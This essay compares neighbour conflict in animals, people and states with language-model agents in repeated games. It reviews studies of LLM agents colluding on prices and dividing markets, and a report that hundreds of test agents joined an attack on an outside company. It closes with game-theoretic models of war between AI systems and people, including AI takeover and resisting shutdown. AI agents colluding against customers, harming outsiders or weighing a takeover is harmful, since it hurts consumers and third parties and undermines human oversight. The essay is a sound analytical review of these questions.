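No one has directly shown that birds which spend the winter with old neighbours fight less in spring because of it. Ramellini and colleagues propose testing this by playing songs or staging intrusions while territories are forming. They also predict that such birds will have more stable boundaries and breed earlier. Breeding early could matter a good deal to superb fairywrens. Pied currawongs feed fairywren nestlings to their own young, and early broods can avoid the peak of this predation.

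Ramellini and colleagues cite female brown-headed cowbirds as evidence of a link between stable company and breeding success. The females laid more eggs in spring if they had kept more consistent company in autumn. But cowbirds lay in other birds' nests and don't raise their own young, so they are a poor guide to how much other birds gain by not having to fight over a nesting territory.

The closest approach to a full test comes from Wytham Woods. Gokcekus, Firth and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of social links contrastingly shape reproductive traits*, followed 754 great tits over three winters, using feeders that recorded each tagged bird's visits. They measured the bond between two birds, A and B, as

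x/(x + a + b)

where x is the number of flocks that contained both birds, a the number with only A, and b the number with only B. Two birds that shared six flocks, while A joined two without B and B joined four without A, would score 6/12, or 0.5. The researchers calculated these scores for birds that later bred next to each other, as well as for mates and flockmates, and compared them with breeding success.

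More sociable birds had more fledglings, and birds with stronger bonds to their mates laid earlier. Birds that shared feeding sites with more birds laid smaller clutches. None of these main findings concerns bonds between breeding neighbours, and the study did not measure fighting in spring.

A more direct test would use only pairs in which both neighbours had survived the winter. If pairs that had flocked together settled their boundaries faster than pairs that had not, flocking together would probably matter in itself. If both kinds of pair settled equally fast, any saving would have to come from neighbours surviving or outsiders being kept out.

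The hypothesis can't explain winter companionship in every case, because golden-crowned sparrows return to the same companions each winter but breed far apart.

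## People and states as neighbours

In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found that people compete more with members of their own group than with outsiders, even though they usually trust and help their own group more. They named this result after the nasty neighbour effect in banded mongooses and other group-living animals.

### A game of attack and defence

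Their experiments used a game between an attacker and a defender. Each player receives 10 units of money, each worth one minute's pay at the average wage in that player's country. Both decide how many units to spend on the contest without knowing what the other will do, and both lose whatever they spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise the defender keeps it.

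If the attacker spends 4 units and the defender spends 3, the attacker keeps 6 and takes the defender's remaining 7, ending with 13, while the defender ends with nothing. If the defender had also spent 4, each would have ended with 6. If neither had spent anything, each would have kept 10, so the cooperative choice is to spend nothing. But a defender who spends nothing can lose all 10 units to an attacker who spends one. As in the war of attrition, no fixed amount is safe for two selfish players, and they do best to vary their spending unpredictably.

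In the main study, 12,863 people in 51 countries played online. They made 27 decisions as attacker and 27 as defender. In each role, they faced one compatriot, 25 foreigners of different nationalities and one stranger whose country they did not know. They got no feedback between decisions, and the researchers paid them for one decision.

People spent more against compatriots than against foreigners and strangers, both in attack (b = 0.346, p < 0.001) and in defence (b = 0.283, p < 0.001). The difference was modest, about a third of a unit out of 10, but it went in the same direction in every country. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, so they are unlikely to have chosen their analysis to get this result. People also spent less against foreigners from countries that were farther away or had less similar values. However, they were about as likely to spend nothing against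 a compatriot as against anyone else.

The effect was weaker in Kenya, where the researchers tested 552 people in Nairobi from four ethnic communities. Each person faced someone from their own community, someone from another community and someone whose community they did not know. People spent more against their own community in defence (b = 0.178, p = 0.036), but the difference in attack was small and could easily be due to chance (b = 0.046, p = 0.586). The Luo and the Kikuyu have a history of violence against each other, while the Kamba and the Luhya have a more peaceful one, but this made no detectable difference to the results.

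In a British sample of 401 people, the effect appeared again in both attack (b = 0.285) and defence (b = 0.198).

### Trusting compatriots and competing with them

Another British study also included a trust game. One player could send some of 5 units to a second player, the researchers tripled what was sent, and the second player could return some of it. People sent more to compatriots than to others and returned more to them (p < 0.001 for both). Yet they also spent more on attacking compatriots than others (b = 0.24, p = 0.003). They spent slightly more on defence against compatriots too, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.31). The paper gives its sample size inconsistently, as 400 people in one passage and 300 in another.

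How much people invested in cooperation barely predicted how much they invested in competition (r = 0.023). Some favoured compatriots in the trust game and also competed harder against them in the contest, while others did only one of these or neither.

Romano and colleagues suggest that people compete harder with compatriots because they see them as rivals for scarce resources. In both British studies, people who felt this more strongly tended to show a larger effect. This resembles the relative-threat explanation, but in the game a compatriot could take no more than a foreigner. If people felt more threatened by compatriots, they must have brought that feeling from outside the experiment.

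The evidence that perceived competition causes the effect is also weak. In a final experiment, 552 people in artificial groups of four could pay to reduce other people's earnings. The researchers tried to create competition within some groups by offering the highest earner a bonus, but this had no effect. Rank did matter. People were harsher towards lower earners in their own group than in the other group, but harsher towards higher earners in the other group than in their own.

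None of these experiments tests the effect of long acquaintance. The "neighbour" was an anonymous compatriot, or a member of the same community or artificial group, who shared no boundary with the player. The two had no history and could not expect to meet again, so they had no past contests to learn from and no reason to fear retaliation. Romano and colleagues advise caution about extending the result to friends, families and small communities. A closer equivalent of the animal experiments would have the same two people play many rounds with feedback, then compare how each treats the other and a newcomer.

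### Why adjacent states fight more often

States resemble territorial animals more closely, because they hold land and may face the same neighbours for generations. In *Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict*, Reed and Chiba (2010) analysed pairs of states from 1885 to 2000. They counted two states as neighbours if they shared a land or river border or had less than 400 miles of water between them. They measured conflict by the start of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

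In an average year, a dispute began in 6.3% of neighbouring pairs and 0.16% of other pairs, so neighbours were about 39 times as likely to start one. The paper's description of them as "97% more likely" does not fit its own figures. Neighbours made up only 4.4% of the observations, but these rates imply that they accounted for about 64% of the disputes.

Estimates of the share of wars that begin between neighbours vary. Reed and Chiba cite a count by Hensel in which two-thirds of full-scale wars since 1816 did. The political scientist Douglas Gibler put the share at nearly 90% for wars fought between 1815 and 1980, according to the Mershon Center's *Settling Borders for Democracy and Profit* (2005).

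These figures count fights between states but not meetings, so they do not show that states treat neighbours more harshly than strangers in the sense used for animals. Biologists compare how an owner responds to a neighbour and to a stranger when each appears at its boundary, but most distant states never appear at each other's boundaries. If an animal meets neighbours 100 times and fights 2% of the time, and meets strangers five times and fights 20% of the time, it has two fights with neighbours and one with a stranger, although it is ten times as likely to fight a stranger when they meet.

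Vasquez (1995), in *Why Do Neighbors Fight?*, considered three reasons why neighbouring states fight each other: proximity, interaction and territoriality. Neighbours can reach each other more easily with their armies. They also deal with each other more often, so they have more to quarrel about. They may also fight because they want the same land. Vasquez complained that researchers had treated the link between borders and war as trivial, on the grounds that a border merely gives states the opportunity to fight.

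Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, found that disputes over territory were more likely to lead to war than disputes over other issues. In Hensel's figures, explicit territorial claims feature in just over a quarter of militarised disputes but more than half of full-scale wars.

But nearly three-quarters of disputes involved no explicit claim to land, so the other two reasons probably matter as well. *The Death of Distance?* (Buhaug and Gleditsch, 2006) found that distance continued to influence disputes and wars as the world became more connected, and rejected the idea that territorial disputes alone explained this. *International Borders and Conflict Revisited* (Brochmann, Rød and Gleditsch, 2012) found more low-intensity conflict between states with longer shared borders, especially where many people lived near the border. A long,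 crowded border gives states more occasions to deal with each other, but it may also give them more land to dispute.

Reed and Chiba tried to separate differences in neighbours' circumstances from differences in how they respond to those circumstances. Neighbours differ from other pairs in trade, alliances, military balance, type of government and the time since their last dispute, among other things. The researchers estimated how often neighbours would have disputes if they kept these characteristics but responded to them as distant states do. The answer was about 1.4% a year. The gap between neighbours and other pairs then splits into two parts:

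6.3 − 0.16 = (1.4 − 0.16) + (6.3 − 1.4)

About 20% of the gap comes from the measured characteristics. Reed and Chiba call the other 80% behavioural and take it as support for the territorial explanation. But that 80% includes the effect of everything they did not measure, such as whether the two states disputed their border. It could reflect a general tendency to be hostile to neighbours, or a few bitter disputes over particular pieces of land.

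Their results also suggest that the kind of contact matters. Neighbours that traded more or had an alliance were less likely to have disputes. Among distant states, allies were more likely to have disputes, perhaps because distant states with nothing in common have little reason to ally or to fight.

### Settled borders

If disputed land is a major cause of conflict between neighbours, they should fight less once they agree on a boundary. Owsiak tested this in *Signing Up for Peace* (2012) with a new dataset of international boundary agreements from 1816 to 2001. Neighbours that had settled their borders were less likely to have militarised disputes or go to war. This remained true after he allowed for whether both states were democracies, which matters because democracies rarely fight each other and are more likely to have settled borders.

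In *Border settlement and the movement toward and from negative peace*, Owsiak, Diehl and Goertz (2017) examined how relationships between states changed from 1946 to 2001. "Negative peace" is the absence of military conflict without the close cooperation found, for example, within the European Union. According to *Study: Best road to peace begins with borders* (University of Texas at Dallas, 2016), rivals that had settled their borders were 122% more likely to move to negative peace, and states already at negative peace were 73% less likely to return to hostile relations if their borders were settled.

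These percentages are relative to rates that the university does not give. If 5 in 100 rivalries with unsettled borders ended in a given period, a 122% increase would mean that about 11 in 100 with settled borders ended, and most rivalries would continue either way.

The university gives the example of Bolivia and Paraguay, which fought the Chaco War over their border before reaching an agreement in 1938. To explain the wider pattern, Diehl argues that a border dispute makes citizens feel threatened, so they give their leaders more freedom in return for protection. Leaders then build up their armies and pursue more aggressive policies. On this account, an agreement removes the territory as a reason to fight and also makes it harder for leaders to justify preparing for war.

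### Whether the agreement causes the peace

Gibler goes further and argues that stable borders explain much of the peace between democracies, because states that feel secure in their territory are more likely to become democratic. Gibler (2012), in *New Article Release*, describes a study with Alex Braithwaite of "hot spots", regions where territorial disputes clustered between 1960 and 1998. Once they allowed for hot spots, two democracies were clearly less likely to fight than other pairs only in peaceful regions, and the difference there was small. But the researchers identified hot spots from territorial disputes, so it is not surprising that hot spots predict further conflict. The result is better evidence that conflict clusters in certain regions than that a boundary agreement would end it.

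In *Exploring the Second Wave of Democratic Peace Critiques*, Park (2011) could not replicate an earlier study by Gibler. Park found that democracy still reduced conflict after allowing for borders, while Gibler's measures of borders had no robust effect of their own. In *Contiguous States, Stable Borders and the Peace between Democracies*, Gibler later replied to a critique by Park and Colaresi, arguing that their finding concerned states that are not neighbours and that his result held for neighbours. Gibler's earlier study had inferred stability from features such as mountains and ethnically divided borders. Owsiak's data record actual agreements, so Park's criticism of Gibler's measures does not directly apply to them.

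The order of events gives some support to Gibler's side. Owsiak and Vasquez found in *The Cart and the Horse Redux* (2016) that almost all neighbouring pairs of states settled their borders before both were democracies, so joint democracy can't be what led most of them to settle.

A more serious problem is that states may settle the borders that were least likely to cause a war anyway. Rider and Owsiak (2021) found that settlement was less likely when the border region contained sources of power, such as strategic ground or valuable resources. In a review of their book, Beard attributes this to a commitment problem. A state that gains such land becomes stronger and may use that strength to demand more, so its neighbour is reluctant to give up anything.

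This could make agreements look effective even if they did nothing. For example, 60 pairs of neighbours might have worthless border land and a 2% yearly risk of a dispute, while 40 pairs have valuable border land and an 8% risk. Suppose 48 of the first group and 10 of the second settle their borders, and settling doesn't change any pair's risk. The average risk would still be about 3% among settled pairs and 6.3% among the rest, so agreements would seem to halve it.

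Allies were also more likely to settle their borders in Rider and Owsiak's data, which suggests that good relations sometimes come before settlement. Rider and Owsiak found the same for democracies, but Gibler and Owsiak's *Democracy and the Settlement of International Borders, 1919-2000* found little evidence that democracies settle more readily. Studying when rivalries end helps with this problem, because all the pairs begin as rivals, but relations may still start to improve before two rivals sign an agreement.

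In *On Dangerous Ground*, Rider and Owsiak report that some rivalries continued even after an agreement settled the border, for reasons they could not yet explain.

### What carries over from animals

Contact alone does not make neighbours peaceful. The evidence for this is fairly firm for states, since neighbours generally deal with each other the most and also have far more disputes than other states do. The animal evidence is consistent with this. Rabbits, for example, responded more strongly the more often they found a neighbour's droppings in their territory. But nobody has counted how many dealings between states pass without trouble, so the evidence does not show that contact makes any single dealing more dangerous.

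Agreed boundaries may help keep the peace, but the evidence for this is less secure. Skylarks were less aggressive towards neighbours than strangers only while their territories were stable, and states with settled borders have had fewer disputes and wars over nearly two centuries of records. The link between settled borders and fewer conflicts is well supported, but it is uncertain how much of it is caused by the agreements themselves. Agreements could work by reducing what each side stands to lose, as the relative-threat explanation suggests. A precise line also makes a trespass easier to recognise, which would help if peace depends on retaliation.

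Familiarity is the hardest of the three explanations to apply to states, because a state can keep the same neighbour for a century while its leaders change many times. Changes of government therefore offer a way to test this explanation. Disputes across settled borders should become more common after such a change if peace depends on leaders knowing each other, but stay about as rare if it depends mainly on the agreed boundary.

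## Repeated dealings among AI systems

Researchers can control an AI agent's partner, payoffs and memory far more closely than they can control a bird's neighbours or a state's government. Most recent experiments use large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and respond to written instructions. The researcher describes a game, usually the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to two models and asks each for a move, then sends both a written record of the moves so far and asks again. The payoffs are only points, which the agents pursue because the researcher instructs them to.

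In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three OpenAI models play ten-round games. If an opponent defected once, GPT-4, the newest of the three, never cooperated again, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round.

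### The same partner or a new one

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the animal tests. The experiment kept the payoffs the same and varied whether an agent met the same partner in every round or a different one each time. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and agents saw a record of the last three rounds. When partners changed, the record showed how the new partner had treated others.

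Scores ranged from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. Agents that met only once scored 0.072 on average. Agents that kept the same partner scored 0.587, and agents whose partners changed scored 0.321. When the record also covered the partner's earlier partners, the score with changing partners fell to 0.227. In theory, an 80% chance of another round was high enough to make cooperation worthwhile whether partners stayed the same or changed.

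A lasting partner seems to help a good deal, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. *CoopEval* gives a margin of about ±0.14 for both figures, 0.587 and 0.321. The experiment also has the same weakness as the standard animal test. A lasting partner is both familiar and likely to return, and an agent may cooperate with it for either reason.

With changing partners, agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, which goes against what reputation should do. But partners had no record only in the first round, so the difference may just reflect a decline in cooperation after that round.

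Gao and Raffo (2026) made a similar comparison in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, using five small, freely available models over 100 rounds. In the human experiment they used as a benchmark, people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. None of the models showed a drop of that size. Qwen cooperated in every round with either kind of partner. With changing partners, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

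This is weak evidence that small models ignore the difference. Gao and Raffo seem to have run each condition only once per model, and they changed more than the partner. Both agents had a record of earlier rounds when the partner was fixed, but in the changing-partner condition, an agent that knew its opponents would change played against one with no memory, so that opponent could not have retaliated.

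In a test of neighbours and strangers, the same owner faces both, and neither experiment fully matches this design. An exact counterpart would have one agent deal with an old partner and a newcomer in turn. A simple program could play both by the same rules, so that only the agent's history with them differed. The agent would also have to be equally likely to meet each again. The researcher could then give the newcomer the old partner's name to see whether the agent responds to the name or to the conduct.

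Gossip might help an AI system learn about a new partner. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that self-interested agents in the *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) experiments could sustain cooperation if they read each other's gossip before acting. In *CoopEval*, scores were low with changing partners, which suggests that a list of past moves alone may not work as well, although the two studies also used different games. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports that current language models tend to judge reputations too leniently, so they can't be relied on to prevent exploitation in the long run.

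### The chance of meeting again

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Each of their main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and of two language models. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, even against an opponent that never forgives a defection, the chance of another round must be at least 1/2 for restraint to match or beat defection in expected score.

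When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 88%. With a 25% chance, the rates were 77% and 87%. With a 75% chance, Gemini's rate fell to 2% but GPT-4o mini's rose to 96%.

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory, but GPT-4o mini's contradicts it. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the more successful players became more numerous in each of its five phases. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini died out after two phases, so its 96% figure comes from only about 120 moves. By the end, two-thirds of the players were copies of Gemini, so its 2% figure partly reflects how it behaved towards other copies of itself.

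Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, between 70% and 90%. This variation made little difference to agents with a lasting partner, which is compatible with the theory because all these values are above the threshold for the payoffs used. Agents with changing partners cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

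*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work comparing algorithms with people. The chance of another round and the reward for cooperating influenced both groups, but the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky.

A known last round is a stricter test of cooperation, because nobody can retaliate after it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in games the models knew would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds.

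Gemini 3 Pro's restraint evidently depended on there being a next round, as the reciprocity explanation predicts. Its partner could have had nine peaceful rounds with it without learning that the tenth would be different. A long record of cooperation therefore does not prove that an agent will cooperate when the relationship is about to end.

### When a longer memory makes things worse

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents cooperate more when they can see more of their shared past, as they should if acquaintance alone made them peaceful. Seven models played four games of up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents that another round with the same opponents was very likely (typically a 99% chance) and varied the number of past rounds they could see from 0 to 80.

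Agents with no record of earlier rounds often defected, while those that could see the last few rounds usually cooperated most. A longer record than that reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, agents cooperated at least 95% of the time however many rounds they could see.

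The content of the record mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length, in which everyone had cooperated, much of the lost cooperation returned. They suggest that a single defection leads to retaliation, and that both then stay in the record for many rounds and prompt further defections. With a short record, both soon drop out of the agents' view.

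Liu and colleagues also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about future rounds. After this training, its cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points, depending on the game. They interpret this as evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning. It also cooperated more in games it had not trained on, which makes it less likely that it was just copying moves but doesn't rule out a general habit of cooperating.

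These results don't refute the familiarity explanation for animals, which is mainly about learning who would win a fight. The agents did not differ in strength, so the record could only show them how the other had behaved, and a long record of bad behaviour gives little reason to keep the peace. Red-winged blackbirds that were still hostile the day after a faked trespass may have had a similar problem.

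### Differences between models and between wordings

In Affonso's experiments, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't quite fair because Opus 4.6 was one of nine larger models that played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy, whereas GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. A model that retaliates will cooperate less if most of its opponents defect.

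The models' responses to the opponent's previous move are a better comparison, and they still differ greatly. After the opponent had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%. After the opponent had defected, the rates were 4.5% and 1.0%. Opus 4.6 therefore behaved much like tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected whatever its partner did, so repeated meetings can't lead to mutual cooperation with an agent like that.

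How a persona is worded can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same persona, a description of the character they were to play, in different formats. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of moves over ten rounds with a plain version and in 23.0% with a more descriptive one. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This 75-point difference is larger than the gap between Affonso's most and least cooperative models.

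In other models, the largest difference between formats was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the description of the game had a smaller effect, at most 19 points for GPT-5.2.

Repeated interaction made the problem worse in three of the four models and slightly reduced it in the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2. Against fixed strategies, the two persona formats changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, about a third as much as when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The effect was probably larger between agents because each responds to the other's defections, so a small initial difference can grow from round to round.

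Affonso did not test different wordings on a large scale, so the cooperation rates describe each model's behaviour under one set of instructions. The benefit of a lasting partner in *CoopEval* would likewise be more convincing if it persisted across several wordings of the same instructions.

### Peace between agents at other people's expense

Agents that cooperate with each other can harm outsiders, as when sellers keep prices high. Suppose two sellers compete for 100 customers a day, each of whom buys one item from the cheaper seller. Each item costs the seller 1 unit. If both charge 2, they split the customers and each makes 50 a day. A seller that cuts its price to 1.90 makes 90 that day, but if the other then sells at cost permanently, neither makes any profit afterwards.

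Each seller faces the same choice as the trespassing neighbour, and keeping the price at 2 pays if the chance of another day is at least 40/90, or about 44%. The sellers then don't undercut each other, and their customers together pay 100 units a day more than if the goods were sold at cost.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of language models set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could see both firms' past prices but had no other way to communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In the main experiment with GPT-4, prices rose above the level that firms would set if they competed only once. Fish and colleagues found similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

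Small changes to the instructions also affected prices here. One version repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first (p < 0.00001), with profits close to those of a monopoly.

Expected retaliation seems to have been part of the reason. On average, an agent answered a price cut with cuts of its own, which faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues also returned to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran it from there. The agent then set higher prices. Biologists can't rerun a season after changing what a warbler expects, so this is more direct evidence for the role of expected retaliation than playback experiments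 can provide.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found, however, that whether prices stayed high depended on how the agents received information and set prices. Agents that saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and chose a price in every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated the range from which they drew prices, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other.

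The two kinds of agent differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the summaries alone caused the result. But if detailed records do help sellers collude, then a longer memory doesn't always weaken cooperation, although it often did in *The Memory Curse*. The effect may depend on whether the record shows high prices that both sellers can maintain or defections that lead to further retaliation.

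Evidence from real markets comes from older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two competitors, profit margins rose after both had adopted such software, but not when only one had. This suggests that prices rose because the programs interacted, and not just because each firm priced better. The paper also notes that collusion is harder to sustain among more firms, so results from pairs of agents may overstate the danger in crowded markets.

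Agents can also avoid conflict by dividing up a market, which is the closest parallel to animal territories. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language models did this when they chose how much of several products to supply. If each firm keeps to its own products, the two don't have to compete, but buyers lose the benefit of competition.

Cooperation can harm outsiders more directly than by raising prices. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents under test had joined an attack on an outside company in July.

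In *CoopEval*, agents scored higher when they could agree on binding payments (0.801) or let a mediator choose their moves (0.695) than when they only kept the same partner. But two sellers could use the same tools to keep their prices high, so whether less conflict between agents is good depends on who bears the losses when they cooperate.

### Erased memories, copies and uncertain identity

Unlike a bird, which remembers its neighbours, a language model doesn't retain a conversation once it is over. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), the software keeps a separate history for each opponent and inserts it into the agent's instructions before each decision. Whoever runs the software can therefore make the agent treat an old partner as a stranger by deleting that partner's history.

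Lost records weaken the incentive to cooperate. Let w be the probability that two agents meet again, and let r be the chance that the record of their past dealings survives until then. If the record is lost, the agents start again as if they had never met, and a past defection goes unpunished. The threshold for restraint therefore applies to wr instead of w. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2, so two agents with a 90% chance of meeting again pass it if their records always survive. If half the records disappear between meetings, wr falls to 0.45 and they no longer pass.

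Unlike neighbouring animals, two agents can also be copies of the same model. If they receive the same information, they will often make the same choice. Suppose an agent expects its partner to match its move with probability q. With the same payoffs, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. This holds even if the two will never meet again. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

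Being copies isn't enough to guarantee cooperation. The agents in each of Liu and colleagues' games ran on the same model, yet cooperation still collapsed in many of the games. Agents can also keep prices high without knowing that they are copies. Fish and colleagues did not tell their agents that the competitor was a computer, let alone that it used the same model.

Shared training also makes neighbours harder to distinguish from strangers. An agent that has dealt with one copy of a model has some idea of how another will behave, much as a skylark may tolerate an unfamiliar male that sings the local phrases. But copies with different instructions can behave very differently, as they did in the persona experiments, so the resemblance could be a poor guide.

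An agent may not know whether it has met its partner before. *SODE* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately hides partners' identities from five agents as they play each other in ten-round matches. The agents see only anonymous totals from earlier matches. An agent can still retaliate within a match, but one that defects in the last round starts the next match with a clean record, as would an agent that could change its name at will.

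A partner can also keep its name but change its behaviour. In Affonso's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, while the later GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6.3%. These figures imply that a company making this upgrade would see defection rise from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double, not the 33-fold increase Affonso warns of. The change is still large, and the company's trading partners might learn of it only when the new model began to defect.

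## Whether stable relations would lower conflict between AI systems and people

The evidence on animals and states suggests an optimistic argument about AI. A reconstruction of it has three steps:

1. Rivals tend to fight less when they know each other, have settled a boundary, can judge each other by past dealings, can retaliate effectively and have future dealings to lose.
2. People and AI systems could have relations of this kind.
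3. Stable relations would therefore lower the conflict we should expect between them.

The animal evidence only partly supports the claim about rivals, since neighbouring groups of banded mongooses deal with each other repeatedly and sometimes fight to the death. The claim about AI is more doubtful. The conclusion also requires that people and AI systems be likely to form and keep stable relations, since the mere possibility of such relations would not lower expected conflict.

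### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a closely related argument that AI systems would have a reason to keep the peace if the law let them own property, make contracts and sue for damage. The argument concerns future systems that have goals people don't share, can plan around what people will do, and could win a fight but wouldn't be sure to.

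One model treats people and AI systems as two players in a prisoner's dilemma. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. For people, "attacking" includes shutting an AI system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For AI systems, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals.

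The threat of punishment doesn't help in this model, because an AI system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A treaty against attacking doesn't help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. People could give AI systems a legal right against shutdown, but people would lose whatever the AI systems gained, so people would have a reason to withdraw the right later.

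Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes, and a court could enforce a contract that small. If each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth slightly more than the 5,000 units from a successful attack. A side that expects more exchanges than that gains more by trading than by attacking.

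This calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end early. If each exchange leads to another with probability w, the expected value of trading is 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only when w is above about 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that peace requires more exchanges. But if w is below about 0.9994, no number of exchanges is enough. Their payoffs are illustrative, so the exact threshold matters less than whether all future trade is worth more to each side than what it could seize now.

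Even when it is, peace depends on trust. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Let V be the long-run value of trade and p the chance that the other side will choose to trade. Trading is worth pV, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so trading is better when

p > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

If V is 5,100, each side has to be at least 91% sure that the other will choose peace. If V is 14,000, 10% is enough. Salib and Goldstein recognise that both peace and war are stable in their final model, and they suggest that granting rights would help by signalling that people intend to trade. They also say that risk dominance, a standard test for choosing between two stable outcomes, selects peace. With their payoffs, that is true only if V is above 6,000, while peace is stable if V is above 5,000.

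Their evidence that trade reduces violence comes from people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade between states to peace as to conflict. The experiment is the best evidence of cause and effect, but it measured votes, not violence. People trading shares also seem very different from AI systems deciding whether to take over.

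### Why rivals may fail to agree

Political scientists now commonly explain war as a failure of bargaining (Lake and Wan 2025, *Paradigm Shift*). War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a division that both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses this idea to ask when people and AI systems would fail to agree on such a division.

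Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the disputed resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% of the original total from war (0.5 × 0.8), so both would prefer any division that gives each more than that. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% (0.7 × 0.8). No division can give both sides that much, so they fight. Familiarity is supposed to solve this problem in animals.

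Goldstein argues that people and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. Test scores don't translate into chances of military victory, and there would be no earlier war to learn from. People may also underestimate systems they are used to thinking of as tools. A long relationship could correct some of these mistakes, but peaceful work shows little about how either side would fight, and both would have a reason to bluff.

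A harder problem arises when the weaker side is getting stronger. Even if both sides agree on their present chances, the stronger side may expect to lose its advantage and attack while it still has it. This is a commitment problem, because the weaker side can't credibly promise not to demand more later.

Suppose the disputed resources are worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period destroys 20% of the resources in both, and the winner takes the remaining 1.6. If people have a 90% chance of winning now, war is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to them. If they wait and their chance falls to 10%, the AI systems can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war in the second period, so people can keep at most 0.28 in that period. Even if the AI systems gave up everything in the first period, peace would be worth at most 1.28 to people, so they would do better to attack. If people's chance of winning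 fell only to 60%, peace could be worth up to 1.68 to them, and a bargain would be possible.

Salib and Goldstein argue that gains from trade avoid this problem, but that holds only if the AI systems would still want to trade after becoming stronger. Suppose trade gives people an extra 0.1 in each period. Peace is then worth up to 1.48, slightly better than war. If people expect the AI systems to stop trading in the second period, peace is worth at most 1.38, and people still do better by attacking.

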